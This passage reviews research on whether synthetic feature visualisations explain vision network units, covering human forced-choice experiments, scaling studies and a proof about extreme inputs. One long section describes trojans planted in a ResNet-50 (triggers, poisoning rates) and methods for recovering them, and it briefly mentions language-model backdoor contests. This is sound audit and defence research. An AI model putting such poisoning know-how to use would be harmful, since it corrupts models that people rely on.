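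That answers the general objection, but the design has a more specific problem. The reference photographs and the correct answer come from the same end of the same ranking, so they may share a whole scene and not just the feature that activates the unit. In the bird-and-branch case, a participant who has seen nine birds on branches will correctly choose the tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A synthetic image that showed only the bird would give this participant less to match. The task therefore rewards knowing what usually accompanies a feature, which synthetic images are meant to leave out.

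For a later experiment with photographs selected in much the same way, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the references rarely had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in question. This rules out the simplest kind of matching, which is by label. But ImageNet labels bird species separately, so nine photographs of birds on branches could have nine different labels.

### Covering part of a photograph

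In that later experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues made both options from the same photograph, so participants could no longer choose by matching the scene. The photograph activated a unit strongly, and each copy had a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to decide which copy still activated the unit more. In the example used for the instructions, the references contained birdlike shapes and the photograph showed a bird, a dog and some water. One square covered the bird and the other covered the dog, so the right answer was the copy with the bird still visible.

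For the real trials, a program moved a 90-by-90-pixel square across the photograph and recorded the activation at every position. One copy had the square where the activation was lowest, and the other had it where the activation was highest. Because the squares might have made the photographs too unnatural to be informative, Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering. The two sets of labels overlapped for 97.8% of the images.

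The experiment tests the claim that synthetic images separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies it. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should lower its activation, and covering another part of the face should not. If the claim is right, people should predict these effects better with synthetic reference images than with photographs.

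They did not. The experiment had 323 crowd workers and covered 18 units of GoogLeNet, with each worker seeing only one kind of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but the kinds did not differ significantly from each other. The workers seem to have tried, since they took between four and nine seconds per trial and the data include only those who passed five checks on attention and understanding. Two of the researchers also did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers.

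People scored 60% without references because the photograph contains clues. A classifier's units often respond to the main object, so covering the object usually matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area. People who saw nine synthetic images therefore scored only 4 or 5 points higher than a simple rule that uses no information about the unit.

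The photographs' advantage disappeared once both options came from the same scene. This fits the suspicion that part of the earlier gap came from matching scenes, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. But the synthetic images didn't gain the advantage that the claim about causes predicts.

The task may be too crude to detect a real difference. In the partly blurred photographs, only the patch that mattered most to the unit was sharp, which almost gave viewers the answer, yet these references helped no more than the others. Each side of the square is also 40% of the picture's width, so it can easily cover both eyes and much of the face. In that case the experiment can't distinguish eyes from faces, the example that motivated it. Accuracy tended to be higher in trials where the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been nearly impossible whatever the references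 showed. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that synthetic images are better at revealing causes, but it can't rule out a modest advantage that a finer test would detect.

### Nine networks

All of these results come from GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the original two-photograph task to more than 1,900 crowd workers, using 767 units from nine networks. They hoped that larger networks would be easier to understand, because having more units reduces the need to store several features in one. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million to 400 million photographs.

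Neither kind of scale helped. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. The study's project page describes GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the eight newer networks, which is a stronger claim than those tests support.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested synthetic images on seven networks and found them less helpful than photographs for all seven. They left the two vision transformers out of this test because the usual search didn't produce coherent images for them. A published method for transformers did, but it relied on adding so much noise that they considered it close to a random search.

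People's scores with synthetic images also tended to be lower for the more accurate classifiers. The cause could be the networks themselves or the method of making the images, which Olah and colleagues developed on GoogLeNet. To reduce the bias toward that network, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term separately for every unit. They made the diversity term as strong as possible while keeping the unit's activation at least as high as for the best photograph. But they kept the rest of the method, and Fel and colleagues later found that it produces too much fine detail in some newer networks. A fairer comparison would use a method designed for those networks.

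One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which also made inverted images more recognisable. With synthetic images, people scored significantly higher on this network than on any other except GoogLeNet. Photographs still helped far more, so noise in the synthetic images can't be the only reason they do worse.

With photographs, participants were right more often when they rated their confidence higher, for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks, so participants apparently had little sense of when they had understood a unit.

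Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released all the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. It contains more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. They wanted other researchers to use it to develop automated scores, because testing people is expensive. They estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Their own first attempts to predict which units people would understand failed. How concentrated a unit's activation was within an image made little difference, nor did how rarely the unit was active.

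### Less extreme photographs

In all the two-photograph trials described so far, one photograph came from the very top of the ranking and the other from the very bottom. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with less extreme photographs on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only about 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would activate the unit more. The two harder versions used the 95th and 85th percentiles. The references remained the same extreme images.

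With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply from around 80%, even in the mildest version. With synthetic images, tested on the ordinary ResNet-50, it fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The units that people understood best in the easy trials were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder trials.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether the harder trials were unfair. If a unit responded very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, references showing the first would be useless for questions about the second. They found that the distribution of activations for each of 15 GoogLeNet units had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for very strong activations. They concluded that the moderately and strongly activating photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. But this doesn't follow, because if a unit responds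 to both cats and cars, its activations for the two could overlap and produce the same smooth distribution. If that happens often, the low scores reflect the choice of extreme references as much as people's failure to understand them. Either way, someone who has studied only a unit's most extreme images can't reliably predict its response to the many more photographs that activate it less strongly.

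### Answering by elimination

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said they relied on the low-activation references. If one of the two photographs clearly belonged with those, they could choose the other without knowing what the unit responded to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They reused trials from the nine-network study but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

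The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. In the original study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the ResNet-50 score is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer score is about 26 points above its own. Scores from tasks of this type are therefore not comparable between networks without such a control.

The control affects the comparison between photographs and synthetic images less. In the second laboratory experiment, two of the four conditions had no low-activation references, and photographs won in both. So elimination can't be the whole explanation for their lead. But it does make the absolute scores for synthetic images look less impressive. The online workers' 65% is only five points above what people achieved on the ResNet-50 with uninformative references. (The two numbers come from different networks, and the low-activation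 references in the control were photographs, so the difference is only a rough guide.)

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2023) used a different task that makes elimination less useful in another way. Participants matched five sets of exemplars, which are natural images that activate particular units, to five units. Random pairing gives only one correct match on average. The researchers designed the task to find an upper limit on how much synthetic images can explain, and concluded that the images are not sufficient.

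### What choosing the right photograph leaves out

All these tasks measure prediction, which is only one part of understanding. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported comparing colours, edges, repeated patterns and the orientation of lines. Someone can find the right photograph by its colour without being able to say what the unit responds to. A person with a correct description, such as "curves that open to the left", can also choose wrongly if both photographs contain faint curves.

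The tasks also differ from the way researchers use synthetic images. In the work on curve detectors, for instance, researchers started with the images and then ran other tests, which participants can't do in the few seconds they spend on a trial. Synthetic images can also reveal inputs that no photograph contains, but a test whose questions are only about photographs doesn't measure this benefit. In the occlusion experiment, however, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, which is close to how researchers usually look at a unit, helped no more than either kind alone. If synthetic images add something to photographs, people couldn't use it in that task.

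Wieland Brendel co-wrote all the forced-choice studies described here except the one by Colin and colleagues, and the three large ones used versions of the same 2017 method. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with dataset examples, either for newer methods such as MACO and EnergyDPS or for sparse autoencoder latents. The raters in the EnergyDPS study, for instance, compared synthetic images only with other synthetic images. Whether better pictures or narrower units would close the gap is therefore still an open question.

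### People and sparse autoencoder latents

The main study by Colin and colleagues tested people on sparse autoencoder latents. For each latent, participants saw one synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that activated the latent strongly, and nine heat maps showing where it was active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active, and others described in their own words what it responded to. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people, and about 6,000 latents from the last layers of six vision transformers. Since everyone saw all three kinds of explanation, we can't tell from the results how much the synthetic image contributed.

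The clicking task has no second option to eliminate. Colin and colleagues scored each click by a heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of the photograph's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for a pixel with the average value. The score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

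For example, suppose the average activation is higher than the activation of 70% of the pixels, so $p_\mu = 0.7$. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with higher activation than only 35% scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the participant clicked where the activation is exactly average.

Clicking on random pixels wouldn't give an average score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Clicks below the average value would score 0.25 on average and clicks above it 0.75, so the overall mean would be $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in the example. $p_\mu$ tends to be higher when a latent's activation is concentrated in a small area, which lowers the score for random clicking and makes the scale slightly harsher on such latents. Networks whose latents had more concentrated activation still tended to score higher, so the harsher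 scale doesn't explain that pattern.

The table gives the clicking score as a percentage, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent (1 means identical in meaning), and people's confidence in their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
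| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People located the latents of all six networks fairly well, though they may have done so partly by clicking on the main object, the strategy that scored 63% in the occlusion experiment. They did worse on the four newer networks, which learned from captions or unlabeled images, than on the similarly sized ViT-B that learned from labels. The networks' performance on other tasks didn't explain the difference, which agrees with the earlier finding that more capable networks are not easier to understand.

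Confidence was again a poor guide to performance. People felt surest about their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, but DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

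## Tests in which the right answer was planted

When a viewer decides that a unit responds to fur, the answer can't be checked, because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary unit responds to. The forced-choice experiments avoided this problem by asking people to predict activations. Researchers can also plant a known answer in the network. For example, they can train a classifier to label photographs that contain a fork as "cicada", compute synthetic images for the cicada class, ask people what the images show, and count "fork" as the right answer.

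Security researchers call such a planted link a trojan or a backdoor, and the fork is its trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans because these resemble unknown flaws. Test photographs can't reveal a trojan unless some happen to contain the trigger.

### Twelve triggers

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and trained it further on ImageNet photographs, some of which they had altered or relabelled. They planted four triggers of each of three kinds:

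| Kind | Trigger and wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole photograph | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

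This required altering about one in 3,000 images for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. Four of the triggers each work on only one class of photograph. The green star makes the network classify wallets as orangutans but doesn't affect other objects this way, because the researchers also added it to other photographs without changing their labels. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

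Casper and colleagues then applied nine methods to each trigger and kept the ten images from each method that scored best on that method's own objective. They recruited 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options with similar colours or meanings, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

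### What people recognised

The best method scored 49% on average, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the report on a follow-up competition. If people guessed evenly among the eight options when they didn't recognise a trigger, this score means they recognised it about 42% of the time, since $0.42 + 0.58/8 \approx 0.49$.

But people may not guess evenly among the eight options. TABOR, a security method for reconstructing triggers, produced little more than noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that this noise sometimes resembled the correct option more than the others, which would make a failed method appear partly successful.

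Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two targeted the output unit for the wrong label, and two targeted ten hidden units in the layer before it. For each target, one version searched over Fourier waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, and the other searched over the weights of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The small-network version that targeted the output unit did well and was among the four best methods. Neither Fourier version showed convincing signs of success. Better settings might have improved the results, because the researchers used off-the-shelf code and some searches on hidden units failed, leaving a plain grey image.

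Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through many units together, while pictures of single units add distracting features. The way they chose the ten hidden units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the units that most raised the wrong label's score. In this layer, doubling a unit's activation raises the score by the unit's weight times its original activation. A general-purpose unit with a weight of 0.2 and an average activation of 1 would therefore raise the score by 0.2. A unit that responded only to smileys might have a weight of 2 but an average activation of 0.01, because ordinary photographs rarely contain smileys. It would raise the score by only 0.02, so the procedure would pass over it even though it best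 reveals the trigger.

No method helped people find the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall score, but its lead was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues also gave the images and options to CLIP, and people did better and more consistently. The comparison slightly favors people because they saw all ten images at once, while for most methods CLIP's score was its average confidence in the right answer over the ten images. If a fork is clear in only three of them, a person can answer correctly from those three. CLIP would average about 39%, even with full confidence in the right answer on those three and confidence split evenly among the options on the rest.

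### Why robust patches did better

The other three of the four best methods all rely on robust patches, which Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, had introduced as a way to find a network's mistakes. An image generator produces a small patch, and the search adjusts the generator's internal activations by $\delta$ to make the patch change the label of any photograph it appears in:

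$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\, L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y\big) + R \,\right]$$

Here $A$ transforms the patch by a random amount $t$ and pastes it into a random photograph $x$ at a random place $l$. $C$ is the classifier, and the loss $L$ is small when $C$ gives the wrong label $y$. $R$ penalises fine patterns.

Feature visualisation can maximise the bullfrog score by producing a bullfrog, which is a correct answer but doesn't reveal the planted smiley. A patch search has to find something that outweighs the rest of a photograph, and ordinary features of the class rarely do. When the 2021 team pasted small photographs of the target class into other photographs, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. A planted trigger is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the photograph, so the search can find it. The search can also penalise patches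 that look like the target class.

Changing the photograph, position and transformation at every step removes noise that works only in one arrangement, as random shifts do in feature visualisation. The generator makes the patch look more like a coherent object. Both help people name what they see, but the benchmark also favours these methods in two ways. Casper and colleagues planted the patch triggers by pasting altered patches at random places, which is nearly what the search does. For a trigger that works only on wallets, they also optimised the patches on photographs of wallets, while feature visualisation used none.

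A readable patch might still work because of a pattern that people don't notice. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* tests this by replacing the patch with a real object. Patches that made a classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the team pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. In such tests, the team presented the six photographs out of 50 on which the object had worked best, so the examples don't show how often these predictions succeed.

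SNAFUE, one of the two methods that Casper and colleagues added in 2023, automates this step. It computes ten synthetic patches and compares their activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural images. It takes the 300 most similar images, leaving out any that the network classifies as possibly showing the target class, and tests them on photographs to find the ten that best produce the wrong label. Participants therefore see natural images, which helped viewers more than synthetic ones in the first forced-choice experiments. But when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the natural images, SNAFUE returned the right one among its top ten in only two cases.

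### The 2024 competition

The follow-up competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had two challenges. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 for the best method that beat 49% on the original twelve triggers. The winners, Yun and colleagues, set a new record by training an image generator to produce robust patches. FEUD, which uses a diffusion model to turn a rough patch into a clearer picture, came second. TextCAVs, which produces words instead of images, came third, and Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation, came fourth.

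In the second challenge, entrants had to find four secret triggers, all of them everyday objects, by any means they liked:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
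| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

These results are in one way more impressive than the multiple-choice scores, because the entrants had no list of options. Several of the wrong guesses probably came from ordinary features of the target class instead of the planted one, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Prototype Generation reports the same problem. When the entrants maximised the class score, strong natural features tended to hide subtler ones such as triggers, so they switched to a different objective.

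The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs estimates how sensitive each network's class score is to a concept such as "carrot", and ranks concepts by how much this sensitivity differs between the two networks. This comparison removes the natural features of the class, because both networks have them. The comparison works well for a planted flaw, but someone looking for a flaw that arose in ordinary training may have no clean network to compare with. The success of TextCAVs shows that this task doesn't require synthetic images.

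The style triggers remained hard to find. The *feud* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, lists the captions that FEUD generated automatically for its pictures. They correctly mention a clownfish, a fork and doughnuts, but none of the four captions for style triggers mentions the style. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in the grass, which fits the target class, a dog breed, better than the trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* concludes that current methods may be unable to show styles, or that people may be unable to recognise these particular ones.

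### Can pictures show that a network is abnormal?

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) used an easier test, in which the pictures only have to look different when something is wrong with the network. It compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. A program measured how far each abnormal network's pictures were from the normal networks' pictures, relative to the distances among the normal ones. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's score was higher than every normal network's score.

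Four of the five methods tested were heat maps. The fifth, caricatures, is activation maximisation with a layer's activations for a photograph as the target direction.

Caricatures detected all the networks with large, general changes, such as those from adversarial training, and all six networks with backdoors. They detected only one of four networks trained on images with the class number printed in a corner. Both caricatures and the heat maps missed the three networks trained without images of a particular class and the one trained on blurred faces.

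Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures were more abnormal for photographs with the trigger than for ordinary ones. In the three earliest of the seven layers they studied, the caricatures were more abnormal for a triggered photograph than for an ordinary one 37 to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. In the deepest layer the figure was 69 to 93%, and for the heat maps it was at least 94%. An auditor could therefore use the caricatures to detect that something had changed, but they were less reliable for identifying which photographs contained the trigger.

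Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made both tests easy, so failing one is stronger evidence against a method than passing is for it. They created half of their backdoors by altering 30 to 50% of the training data, whereas the 2023 benchmark altered one image in 3,000 for a patch. Detecting all six backdoors is therefore only modest evidence for caricatures.

### How much the planted answers resemble natural ones

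Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong links between a trigger and a label, so finding them may be much easier than finding natural flaws. The researchers also gave every method the class that the trojan made the network predict, whereas a real auditor might have to check all 1,000 classes. They chose triggers that most people would recognise, which is why *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicts that strong regularisation will help. It could be a disadvantage, though, for a unit that responds to something without a name.

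Whether people found a trigger seems to depend more on its form than on how strongly it was linked to the label. The style triggers changed the label at least 82% of the time, but nobody found them reliably. The natural objects worked less than half the time, yet several methods revealed them. A fork can appear as a distinct object in a picture, while viewers have to recognise wood grain across a whole image that also contains features of a capuchin.

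Failure on this benchmark is also hard to interpret. There are only four triggers of each kind, so a different choice of styles or answer options could change the result. More importantly, a feature visualisation that shows a bullfrog but not the smiley leaves out something that reliably activates the bullfrog unit, but it may still be a good description of what usually activates it.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models in which the strength of the planted link can be adjusted. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute. For example, a vase detector might give a lower score if the vase isn't ceramic. An agent based on a language model generated and edited images to work out the rule, then checked its conclusions on new images. Its explanations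 predicted the models' scores less well when the planted link was weaker, which is consistent with the warning about strong trojans.

In ten further models, the score depended on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The same can happen with a polysemantic unit, where one convincing explanation can end the search too early. But the results don't directly test activation maximisation on hidden units, because these models are assembled from separate networks and the images come from written prompts instead of gradient-based search.

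Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, reconstruct triggers by using derivatives to guide a diffusion model towards the wrong label. They argue that searching over pixels often produces adversarial noise, which fools clean networks too. They tested their method on TrojAI, a benchmark of clean and trojaned classifiers. In the most recent round they used, it distinguished clean from trojaned classifiers with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the best alternative. However, nobody had to recognise the trigger, and a pattern can expose a trojaned network without resembling what the attacker planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) finds that networks with a backdoor also respond to triggers that nobody planted, so an image that looks nothing like the planted trigger may still correctly show something the network responds to.

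Neither of these 2025 studies asked people to identify a planted trigger from synthetic images. The backdoor contest at SaTML 2026 was about language models. The closest test for text is in ContextBench, where searches for planted passwords rarely succeeded.

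## Whether an extreme input reveals ordinary behaviour: a measurement and a proof

Even a perfect description of a synthetic image covers only one input, and an extreme one. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which examines a model that predicts brain activity, the optimised stimulus drove the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. According to the paper, this shows only that the search found a point that photographs don't reach, not that the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense.

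In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether such extreme inputs reveal how a network handles ordinary ones. They offered a measurement inside a network and a mathematical proof, neither of which needs human viewers.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

A classifier's output for "cat" depends on the activations in all the layers before it. If the synthetic image for that output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet. They used class outputs because, unlike with hidden units, we know what these should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, computed ten synthetic images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and recorded the activations in 138 layers and sublayers.

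For a pair of images, they ranked a layer's activations from weakest to strongest and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that both images put the activations in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. They averaged this over pairs of photographs from the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a synthetic image and a photograph of its class ($\rho_{\text{syn}}$). The score for a layer is

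$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

so 1 means that the synthetic image is as similar to the photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of something else. For example, correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.23 give a score of 0.1. Comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used only a sample of the pairs even for their ten classes.

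The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose after that. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were as similar to photographs of pizza or aeroplanes as to the synthetic cat. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The rise in the late layers is weak evidence for the method, because the search maximised an output that the network computes from those layers. Their activations therefore have to look somewhat cat-like, however they were produced.

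A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images scored low only because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recomputed the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but which standard networks classify 10 to 15% less accurately, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Same-class photographs in these collections were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So a moderate change in the data can't explain the low scores, though they accept that a much larger one might.

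### Does a different path mean no explanation?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This goes further than their measurement supports, because the correlation covers every activation in a layer, up to 802,816 of them, but the class output may depend mainly on a few.

Suppose a layer has 100 units. A photograph of a cat and the synthetic image both activate the same two paw units most strongly, but they rank the other 98 units in unrelated orders. The expected rank correlation between them is about 0.06. Suppose also that the average correlation is 0.30 between photographs of cats, partly because they also share sofas and carpets, and 0.05 between photographs of different classes. The synthetic image then scores (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.04. It would get this low score even if the cat output depended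 only on the two paw units, which it activates most strongly.

Only an intervention on the activations could rule this out, and the check on GoogLeNet does not include one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which makes a similar layer-by-layer comparison for heat-map methods, uses similarity to measure how well the activations are preserved and a separate intervention to establish that the output depends on them.

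Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features. They object because the middle and late layers supposedly respond to parts of objects, so a picture that explains "cat" should resemble real cats in those layers. This is a serious problem for pictures of class outputs, but it's less clear what follows for hidden units, which they didn't test. A curve detector, for instance, has few layers before it, and other tests confirmed what its pictures suggested.

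They describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because a picture can't explain how the network processes photographs if it reaches the output by a different route. The paw example shows, however, that a low score doesn't quite prove the route is different. A high score proves even less. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, and viewers would still wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, but they don't resolve the bird-and-branch problem either.

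### Synthetic images that pass

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the check. *Feature Accentuation* did so with its altered photographs. Its search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in a chosen layer, preferably an early one. Ordinary feature visualisations again did badly. The altered photographs, however, were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other, and the paper calls them "supernatural" for this reason.

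A simple model makes that result less surprising. Suppose the activations for each photograph of a cat are a pattern common to all cats plus some individual variation, and the activations for any two photographs have a correlation of $\rho$. The common pattern then has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each photograph's activations, which is 0.5 when $\rho$ is 0.25. An image that exaggerates what cats have in common should therefore correlate more strongly with real photographs than they do with each other, so a score of 1 isn't the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues take it to be.

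The method also passes partly by construction, since it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from that photograph's activations. The similarity fell towards that of ordinary feature visualisations without the penalty. A very strong penalty made the similarity excellent in the early layers but worse in the later ones.

These images can still mislead. A search that started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the "school bus" output changed the picture substantially, although that output was among those the iguana inhibited most. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a heat map that hides changes in places that didn't contribute to the original activation.

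In a small experiment, people predicted which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit, after seeing an explanation of a similar but atypical photograph. They were right 58.4% of the time with the altered photographs, 55.9% with the usual top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about five points, so the 2.5-point lead over the usual top photographs is not very convincing.

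VITAL also takes its targets from real photographs, but it might not pass the check, because it ignores the position of each activation, which the check takes into account. In the earlier example with four positions, an image that matched its targets exactly would have a rank correlation of only 0.4 with the photograph.

Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the photographs' clusters. Images from the older Fourier method fell on a single point, away from any photograph. Such maps distort distances, but the result suggests that synthetic images can produce activations unlike those of photographs even in late layers, where GoogLeNet's scores rose.

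### What the two extremes determine

The measurement covers only one network and one way of making images, while the proof is about what a viewer could learn if the search worked perfectly. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an image $x$ whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the image $x_{\min}$ with the lowest activation, the image $x_{\max}$ with the highest, and their activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and must predict $f(x)$ for other images.

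Real searches fall short of this. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50 and found that images from MACO and the Fourier method activated them less on average than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, so those searches hadn't come close to the maximum.

A viewer can make one safe prediction without looking at the images at all, which is to guess $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$ every time. No activation lies outside the range, so the guess is never wrong by more than half of it. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the images can guarantee anything better. Call such a method a decoder, and let $D(x)$ be its prediction. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is a unit $f'$ with the same two extreme images and the same two activations for which

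$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, two units $f$ and $g$ might each take a single-pixel image with value $x$ between 0 and 1. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second is $g(x) = 0.01x$ up to $x = 0.99$ and then climbs steeply to 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their feature visualisations are identical. But at $x = 0.9$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.009. A viewer who doesn't know which unit it is can do no better than guess about 0.45, which is wrong by about 0.45 for either unit.

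The pair of functions in the proof reaches the full half. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs to the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point they differ by the whole range, so any prediction is wrong by at least half of it for one of them. (The flat parts mean that other inputs tie for the minimum or maximum, but a very slight slope would remove the ties and barely change the gap.)

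The viewer can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. At $x = 0.9$, it is closer to the maximum for $f$ and to the minimum for $g$.

### How much a viewer would need to know

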